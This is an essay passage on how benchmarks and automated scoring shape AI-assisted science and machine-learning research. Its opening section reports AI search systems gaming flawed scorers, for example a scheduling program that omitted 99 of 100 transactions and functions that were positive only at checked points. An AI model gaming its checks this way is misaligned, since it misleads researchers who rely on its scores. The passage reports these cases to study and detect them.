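### Programs that exploited the scorer

A flaw in the scoring program can do more damage than adaptive overfitting. Oved and colleagues give a well-documented example, from a task in which a program must schedule 100 database transactions so that they finish as early as possible. The score is

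$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1 + \text{finishing time}}$$

In a task that gave schedules of 100 transactions higher scores for finishing earlier, the best valid schedule finished at time 227 and scored 4,386. A search method called AdaEvolve found a program whose schedule finished at time 46 and scored 21,277, about four times any earlier result, because it scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. The scorer checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all of them were included.

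The researchers found the flaw because they ran each method 40 times. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this trick, so a paper that reported three runs would have had about a 15% chance of including one. A subtler case is more worrying because its score would look like ordinary progress to anyone who didn't read the program. The best program from another method, OpenEvolve, left out about 45 transactions in one of three workloads and scored 4,973, which is 13% above the valid result.

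Georgiev and colleagues saw a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve. For example, a problem may require a function to be positive everywhere, while the scorer checks only a finite set of points. A search can then find a function that is positive at those points and negative between them.

Language models are also risky as judges. In *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025), researchers wanted programs that explain what a mathematical formula counts. A computer could check the counts but not the explanations, so they asked a language model to grade those. Repeated grades for the same program covered the whole range of possible scores. A search that keeps the top scorer among hundreds of programs will often keep one that scored high by chance.

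New test data would not have exposed any of these tricks. The scheduler that skipped 99 transactions would also skip transactions in a new workload and score just as well.

### Proofs and proxies

How much this matters depends on how close the score is to what researchers want.

| Task | What the computer checks | What researchers want |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every logical step | A correct proof of the theorem |
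| Circle packing | That no circles overlap, and how large they are | A better packing |
| COVID forecasting | Forecasts against past admissions | Good forecasts of future admissions |
| Batch integration | 13 metrics on labeled cells | Real biological differences between cells |

In the top two rows, passing the check means reaching the goal. Anyone can verify whether a packing breaks the record. A proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, is correct if Lean accepts it and the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

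Georgiev and colleagues took one result from a score to a proof. AlphaEvolve's score for a family of point sets came from testing them on many prime numbers, which can't prove anything about other primes. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved that the construction works in general, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. For a harder, four-dimensional version, AlphaProof could not translate the proof, and the mathematicians checked it by hand.

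Mathematics has since advanced quickly. Taylor (2026) points out in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that OpenAI's new results in the summer of 2026 came with proofs that others could check independently. But checking a proof, even perfectly, doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving or help people understand it.

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, the proof-checking software. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a computer can check a proof against formal rules, but someone has to test a predicted protein function by making the protein and trying it in a living system. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, AI's clearest breakthroughs in science have come in fields that already had good data, such as structural biology and materials science.

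In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see the same divide within AI research, a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They asked expert reviewers to judge papers by leading AI agents, and the reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) summarizes similar findings from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. One reason is that developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easier in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers.

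The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Few such tests exist, and their results depend on a few people's opinions. In the same essay, Kapoor and his co-authors also announced a research organization built around this view. On the other hand, a workshop in 2025 accepted a paper written entirely by an earlier version of The AI Scientist, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026).

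### More ideas than anyone can test

Systems like ERA can only work on questions that come with a score, and this makes those questions cheaper to pursue. Aygün and colleagues say it cuts the time needed to explore a set of ideas from weeks or months to hours or days. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, offer a simple way to think about what follows. They define how worthwhile it is to pursue an idea as

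$$P(H) = \text{expected scientific value} - \text{expected cost}$$

Suppose a hard question has a value of 10 and takes 8 units of effort, and an easier question that a computer can score has a value of 6 and takes 5. Value minus effort is 2 for the hard question and 1 for the easier one, so the hard question is the better choice. If AI cuts the effort for the easier question to 1, the difference rises to 5 and the easier question becomes the better choice, although it is no more important than before.

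Choosing the easier question makes sense in this example because it yields more science for the money. The field loses when researchers misjudge the numbers. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues warn of "illusions of pursuitworthiness", in which a quick and easy method makes an idea seem more promising than it is. When a prediction is easy to make, researchers can also overlook the cost of the experiment needed to check it.

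*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. They also reported a shift toward safer questions.

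Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the time saved checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

These are respondents' own impressions, and the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Google also sells the tools. A growing backlog could help a laboratory by giving it more ideas to choose from, but as in drug discovery, a longer list of candidates helps very little if the score that ranks them poorly predicts which will succeed.

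Two other company studies describe how scientists use AI. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzes about 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used Claude most for tasks it already did well, not for the problems they considered hardest. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzes more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Scientists exploring new directions often asked the AI to suggest what to investigate, so AI also influences the choice of questions that have no score.

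None of this shows that scientists have dropped a valuable question because of AI. The systems are too new, and a survey can't establish whether research as a whole has narrowed. Establishing that would require counting what people publish.

### Hidden tests, limited queries and laboratories

Fresh hidden tests are the best-established remedy for adaptive overfitting. Kaggle's final rankings depend on one, and so did ERA's single-cell result. Public tests tend to become less reliable over time. Aygün and colleagues also tested ERA on GIFT-Eval, a forecasting benchmark, using its leaderboard as of May 2025. By August, the benchmark's organizers had changed the rules for one category because many of the large pretrained models had been exposed to test data. For epidemic forecasts, a fresh test requires little more than waiting. Submitting ERA's forecasts every week for a season would rule out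 the objection that it had used revised data.

Organizers can also limit what each query reveals. When Bertran and colleagues repeated their experiment but told the agent only whether each new model beat its previous best, the agent did as well as before, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. Limiting the answers also restores a statistical guarantee. With 50 queries and at most seven improvements, the agent can receive only about 14 million different sequences of answers up to the seventh improvement. Researchers can therefore treat the search as if it had chosen among 14 million models fixed in advance, and the margin of error grows only with the logarithm of that number. With 5,000 test cases, the margin is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh.

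An alternative is to add a little random noise to the scores, as *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) does. In the worst case, this allows quadratically more queries than reporting exact scores. Few benchmarks do it, perhaps because contestants want exact scores and overfitting has usually been mild without noise.

Neither remedy would have stopped the program that skipped 99 transactions. To catch flaws like that, researchers have to read the winning programs, run each search many times, and write a separate checker. The circle-packing system had one, which is easy to write for a problem with exact rules, but nobody can write a complete checker for a task like batch integration.

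A laboratory experiment tests the claim itself, and a program can't improve its result by finding a gap in the scoring code. Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses, has had results validated in three areas of biomedicine, but Stanford HAI says the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries is still short.

Testing is slow and expensive, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. James Zou, a Stanford biomedical data scientist who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that robots can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. A funder who wants more confirmed discoveries may therefore get more from paying for experiments than for another system that generates ideas.

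## What studies of many fields at once have found

Histories of single fields can't show whether benchmarks usually narrow research, because people tend to write up the striking cases. Several groups have instead tracked which datasets thousands of researchers used, which methods they published on and how widely their topics ranged. Most of this work covers machine learning, where benchmarks are most common. The groups all found that research is concentrated, but it is much harder to tell from these data whether benchmarks are the reason.

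### The same few datasets

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, analyzed Papers With Code, a website where machine-learning researchers catalog datasets and results. Their main sample covers 26,691 papers from 133 communities, each working on one kind of task, such as face recognition. To measure how unevenly a community uses its datasets, they borrowed the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If a community has $n$ datasets, and its papers used dataset $i$ a total of $x_i$ times, then

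$$G = \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\,\bar{x}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average number of uses and the first factor corrects for small samples. $G$ is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. A community with four datasets, one used 70 times and the others 10 times each, has a $G$ of 0.60.

That was the median in 2020. Koch and colleagues estimate that $G$ rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after allowing for each community's size and age. In the four-dataset example, a rise of that size would take the leading dataset's share from about 62% to 70%.

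In the median community, 57.8% of dataset use involved data created for a different task. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images tested their systems on data made for that purpose. Most of the datasets in a typical community were created for its own task, but researchers used these less than those created for other tasks. Twelve institutions, mostly Western and elite, had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all use.

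*DataFinder* (2023) reports a similar pattern. In every field it covers, more than half of the papers that use a public dataset use one of the five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers use KITTI, the self-driving benchmark.

Koch and colleagues point out that some concentration is healthy, because a community has to work on a benchmark together to learn whether it is good. They suspect that the institutions behind the popular datasets shape the field's agenda, but say they can't test this with their data. The catalog is also incomplete. If it tends to miss obscure papers that use obscure datasets, the true concentration is lower than the estimate.

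In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) followed 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, using results collected on the website Papers With Code. From a sample of 365 papers, they estimate that the site had captured only about a third of record-setting results, but they had no better source. About half of the benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates, so many were hardly used.

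Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 curves of record scores by shape, covering the 654 benchmarks with enough data. Of these curves, 460 rose fairly steadily, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat for a long time before jumping. A flat curve is hard to interpret because the benchmark may have reached its ceiling, researchers may lack a better method, or they may have lost interest. Ott and colleagues measure each improvement against the distance between the first and best results so far. A benchmark whose record went from 40% to 50% to 52% therefore has the same curve as one that went from 85% to 95% to 97%, even though the first may be far from solved.

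More than a fifth of the curves, 241 in all, stalled for a while and then jumped, so a stalled score is a risky basis for deciding what to give up.

### How good the tests are

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. They selected these from 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, using keywords and a language model.

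| What the benchmark papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they were testing | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Estimated uncertainty or ran a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions in the review were contested, especially for terms like "harmlessness". Some tests also inherited limitations from their source. For example, an exam that bans calculators will use numbers that are easy to work with, so a benchmark that reuses its questions is a poor test of arithmetic with larger numbers. According to the review, GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, is a good test of such problems, but its scores are weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general.

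Most of the papers were coded by only one expert. On the 46 that two people coded, agreement was moderate, at 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026), a study of the benchmarks that developers choose to highlight, suggests that including them wouldn't have made the review's findings more favorable. Many are presented as measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence, with construct validity played down, though they mostly test science and mathematics.

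Neither review covers what researchers did with the scores. Researchers in a field with hundreds of poor tests can still choose their problems sensibly if they don't take the tests too seriously.

### Why neural networks took over

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks helped turn AI research into an "epistemic monoculture", a field that pursues knowledge in only one way. They interviewed 45 researchers, officials and executives, and analyzed about 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. They searched the papers for keywords from five approaches to machine learning and estimated how quickly new papers on each were appearing. The rate for neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while the rates for the other four stayed roughly level.

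When a method's yearly output stays level while its field grows, its share of papers shrinks. Suppose 500 papers a year are about support vector machines, and the field grows from 5,000 papers a year to 15,000. Their share falls from 10% to about 3%, even if nobody stops working on them. So the counts are consistent with newcomers choosing neural networks while most established researchers kept working on their existing methods.

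Koch's research page, the University of Chicago's *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning*, calls the move to benchmarks "pivotal" in the field's collapse onto deep learning. A revised version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes the relationship between benchmarks and deep learning as a symbiosis. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which large neural networks are unusually good at, and because it is hard to see how these networks work, reviewers have little besides the score to judge them by. The safest way to publish is therefore to improve slightly on the current best system.

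The decline of learning curves in machine-learning papers supports this account. Early papers often included these curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and so make it easy to see when a method learns a lot from little data. Tables of final scores have largely replaced them, making that strength harder to demonstrate.

But benchmarks were in use long before the field converged. DARPA's common tasks began in 1987, and Koch and Peterson themselves describe the next 25 years as quite varied. Decision trees, support vector machines and several kinds of Bayesian model were each popular for a time. If ranking by accuracy were enough to force a field onto one method, the field should have converged in the 1990s.

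Cheap computing fits the timing of neural networks' rise much better. Around 2012, researchers had both graphics chips and very large labeled datasets, which other methods couldn't exploit as fully. Koch and Peterson agree that cheap computing was necessary, and they treat benchmarks as the conditions that allowed neural networks to outgrow all other methods.

Most of the industry money arrived later. Google started Google Brain in 2011, but Facebook opened its AI laboratory in 2013 and Google bought DeepMind in 2014. By 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta were spending at least $20 billion a year on AI research, against a little over $6 billion from the US government. This money can hardly have started the change, but it may well have prolonged it. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was the path of least resistance because, unlike seeking an intellectual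 breakthrough, it guaranteed some improvement.

The simplest explanation for the rise of neural networks is that they were better. AlexNet led its rivals by about ten points, and neural networks went on to win in speech, translation and protein structure. Different people designed those tests and used different scoring rules, so a quirk of a single benchmark can't explain the wins. Koch and Peterson object that "better" here means more accurate, and that large networks need enormous amounts of data and electricity and can't explain their decisions. That objection is fair for some uses, but someone who wants a recording transcribed mostly wants an accurate transcript.

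Language research offers a rough check. Koch and colleagues found that concentration on a few datasets grew more slowly there than elsewhere, and that language researchers mostly tested on data made for their own task. They nevertheless took up neural networks as thoroughly as vision researchers did. Dependence on a few datasets was apparently not needed for a field to settle on one method. (Language researchers still ranked systems by score, so this doesn't acquit benchmarks in general.)

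Benchmarks sped up the change, as the ImageNet contest did in vision, but on this evidence they probably didn't decide its direction. What the field lost is also unclear. Koch and Peterson don't name a method that stagnated after 2013 and later proved valuable, and they note that millions of people still use the older methods where neural networks are impractical.

### AI in 41 million papers

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues studied scientists who use AI as a tool. According to the magazine Physics World, their data cover 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics. The researchers used a language model to identify the papers that used AI. Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, receive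 nearly five times as many citations and become research leaders 1.4 years earlier, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*.

To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew samples of AI papers and of other papers from the same field, and compared the diameters of the regions the samples covered. In their 2024 preprint, the median diameter for AI papers was 4.63% smaller, and it was smaller in all six disciplines.

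The university's announcement describes this as AI shrinking the range of topics that science studies, but a comparison of two groups of papers can't show that. If a field publishes 1,000 papers a year without AI and then adds 200 that use it, the field covers at least as many topics as before, even if all 200 are about a few popular subjects. The range narrows only if scientists write the AI papers in place of more varied ones, which may be happening.

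The gap in output has a similar problem, because ambitious and well-funded scientists may be quicker to adopt AI. The preprint does rule out some explanations for the clustering. A topic's existing popularity, its impact and whether funders favored it were almost unrelated to how much its researchers used AI. An obvious remaining explanation is that AI needs data, and some topics have far more of it than others.

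By contrast, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) finds that basic research moved toward less-studied proteins after AlphaFold, growing by 15% to 40% for proteins that previously had no known structure relative to those that already had one. Early-stage drug development has not made the same shift so far, and experimenters are solving new structures at almost the same rate as before.

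AlphaFold came out of the most benchmark-driven area of biology, and it seems to have broadened the research that uses it. One reason may be that its predictions cover nearly every known protein, including those few people study. An AI tool that works only where data is plentiful would be more likely to draw researchers to the same topics.

### Ideas that score badly at first

In *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) make the most developed case that benchmarks cause a loss nobody can see. They borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another. Some of the bones in the mammalian ear, for example, were once part of the jaw. Ideas can also find an unexpected use, but only if people haven't abandoned them by then. When one measure of success dominates,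 people drop ideas that score badly, and the field loses the uses those ideas might have had later. Lotfi and colleagues call this loss an "exaptation tax".

Several tools that became important in machine learning came from work on other problems or attracted little interest at first. Chips designed for video games turned out to be well suited to training neural networks. U-Net, a network designed to outline structures in medical images, became the core of many image generators. The LSTM, a network with a form of memory, attracted few citations for years after 1997 while researchers favored support vector machines, but it later powered voice assistants. The mathematics behind backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors.

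Most of these examples support the general point about unexpected uses much better than the complaint about benchmarks. Graphics chips and U-Net succeeded at their original purposes. Backpropagation did not become popular in AI until 1986, a year before DARPA's first common task. Another example is generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another is trained to spot the fakes. The 2014 paper claimed no improvement over existing methods, and the conference accepted it even though a reviewer doubted that it was strong enough.

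The attention mechanism, one of the most widely reused ideas in AI, is another awkward example. It lets a network focus on the relevant words of a sentence, and both modern language models and AlphaFold 2 rely on it. Lotfi and colleagues credit it to a community of computational linguists who kept their own standards. But it came from machine translation in 2014, when the field was devoted to a single, much-criticized metric, BLEU, which nearly every translation paper of that decade reported.

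Lotfi and colleagues are right that researchers neglected neural networks in the 1990s and 2000s partly because support vector machines looked stronger on the benchmarks of the day. But benchmark scores had nothing to do with an earlier period of neglect. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book proving that the simplest neural networks can't solve certain easy problems. The book was so harsh that it badly damaged the career of Frank Rosenblatt, the networks' chief advocate, and interest in neural networks mostly died until the 1980s.

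Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the ideas that vanished. They compare the situation to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will turn out to matter. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a published idea, unlike an extinct species, can be revived decades later. But a field does lose the people who know how to make a neglected method work, and rebuilding that knowledge takes time.

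Their examples also leave out the failures, and as with Bourlard's protest, the case for protecting low scorers depends on how many of them are bad. Lotfi and colleagues argue that being wrong would cause only "some inefficiency". The same argument would justify funding almost any neglected idea, and there isn't enough money to fund them all.

Hao and colleagues' study doesn't include computer science or measure benchmarks, though some writers cite it as evidence that benchmark culture narrows AI research. They also cite a more relevant study by Klinger and colleagues (2020), which analyzed 110,000 AI papers and found that the range of themes had stopped growing and that companies' research was less varied than universities'.

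The argument is more convincing about the future. Lotfi and colleagues distinguish between whether a machine can do something intelligent and whether it can do so while being safe, aligned with human values and open to inspection. Everyone can agree on whether a photograph contains a bird, but people disagree about what "aligned" or "fair" means, and some reasonable definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible. A benchmark adopted now could lock in whichever definition came first, and Bean and colleagues' figures on contested definitions suggest that the risk is real. The distinction is less sharp than Lotfi and colleagues make it, though, because the quality of a translation is also a matter of human judgment, and flawed scores helped with that problem for two decades.

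### What the field was like without benchmarks

Koch and Peterson criticize the monoculture, but their history of AI before 1987 is also one of the better arguments for benchmarks. The field's founders could not agree on what artificial intelligence meant. John McCarthy thought it required formal logic, Marvin Minsky thought it would emerge from many simple parts working together, and each built a separate school. McCarthy later admitted, "I think we don't talk to each other as much as we should."

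Nobody had a way to settle such disputes. Researchers demonstrated their programs on toy problems, such as stacking virtual blocks, and promised that the methods would scale up. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. DARPA gave large grants to a small circle of researchers at a few universities, who also helped plan the agency's program. The grantees kept to a "code of silence" to avoid embarrassing one another in front of the agency. When their explanations of the military value of their work were too weak, agency staff wrote the explanations for them.

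Researchers had varied ideas in those years, but they couldn't make use of that variety because they had no way to tell which ideas were right. Critics of benchmarks who want more pluralism need to explain how it would avoid this problem.

The statistician David Donoho makes the case for benchmarks in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024). As Lotfi and colleagues summarize it, progress speeds up when researchers share their data and code and compete on common challenges. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility", because anyone can rerun a result, compare it with their own and build on it without negotiating with its authors. This breaks down when papers copy one another's scores, as translation papers did with BLEU.

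In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt accepts most of the criticisms of benchmarks, including that they serve the interests of big technology companies. He still considers it undeniable that benchmarks have driven progress, and thinks the field lacks a scientific account of why they work.

Benjamin Recht, who led the retest of ImageNet, replied to Donoho in 2024 that machine learning resembles a giant genetic algorithm. It "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible", he wrote, and ignores the others. His concern is with problems where no one can say whether one attempt is slightly better than another. Bourlard's complaint about local minima in speech recognition was different, because he worried that researchers would keep making small improvements to the wrong approach.

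In a separate study, Ott and colleagues compared what doctors and other clinicians said they wanted from AI with the available medical benchmarks. Clinicians most urgently wanted help with documentation and administrative work, and there were no benchmarks for either. But by 2024, Koch and Peterson listed taking doctors' notes among the things AI systems did well. General progress on language, measured by quite different tests, had made this possible without a dedicated benchmark. A field can sometimes reach one goal by working on a related one, so it is hard to know in advance which goals it will miss.

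### Proposed reforms

Lotfi and colleagues want to keep benchmarks and add other ways for research to succeed. A conference could rank its submissions twice, once weighting novelty heavily and once on benchmark results, and accept the top papers from each list. Reviewers could choose at random among papers of nearly equal merit. Funders could give limited-term support to work that can't yet be compared with anything, then check what came of it.

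Researchers can still compete on a single number when a benchmark combines several tests into one score. *State-of-the-Art*, a commentary on benchmark culture, points out that the headline score of GLUE, a popular language benchmark, was the unweighted average of the scores on its nine tasks.

*Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) proposes changing what counts as a result. Researchers would state an idea, work out what it predicts about a network's behavior, and design an experiment to test that prediction. For example, the training method Mixup has a network learn from blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions. If the idea is right, the network's output should change smoothly and roughly linearly as one image fades into another. A small laboratory can check this without beating anyone's record. The proposal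 resembles what Hermansky and Morgan asked of speech researchers in 2003 and has the same difficulty, since reviewers would have to judge whether an idea is interesting.

*Position: Benchmarking Is Broken* (2025) calls for more central control through a single, constantly updated framework with strict quality checks, and compares this to the care that goes into college entrance exams. Such a framework might well fix leakage and unfair comparisons, but it wouldn't help work that doesn't fit it, and could put that work at a greater disadvantage.

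Parts of these reforms already exist. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* judges papers on correctness and significance and does not require a record score. Some science funders choose among similar applications by lottery. The NeurIPS conference has a track for papers about datasets and benchmarks. Lotfi and colleagues mention the journal and the lotteries but give no results for either.

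One popular remedy is to build more datasets. Koch and colleagues found that most communities already created more datasets than they borrowed, but used the borrowed ones anyway. They doubt that better rewards for creating datasets would be enough, and want funders to pay for high-quality ones from less wealthy institutions. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. Seven of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard and none of the unpopular ones did, while launching a dataset through a competition made no apparent difference. The sample was small, and leaderboards may have gone to datasets that were already promising, so this is weak evidence at best.

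Lotteries would be the easiest reform to test properly. When a funder chooses by lot among applications of similar quality, the winners and losers differ only by chance, so any later difference in what they produce is due to the grant. A funder that did this for work without benchmark results, and waited ten years, could estimate how often such ideas succeed, which is missing from the argument about shelved ideas.
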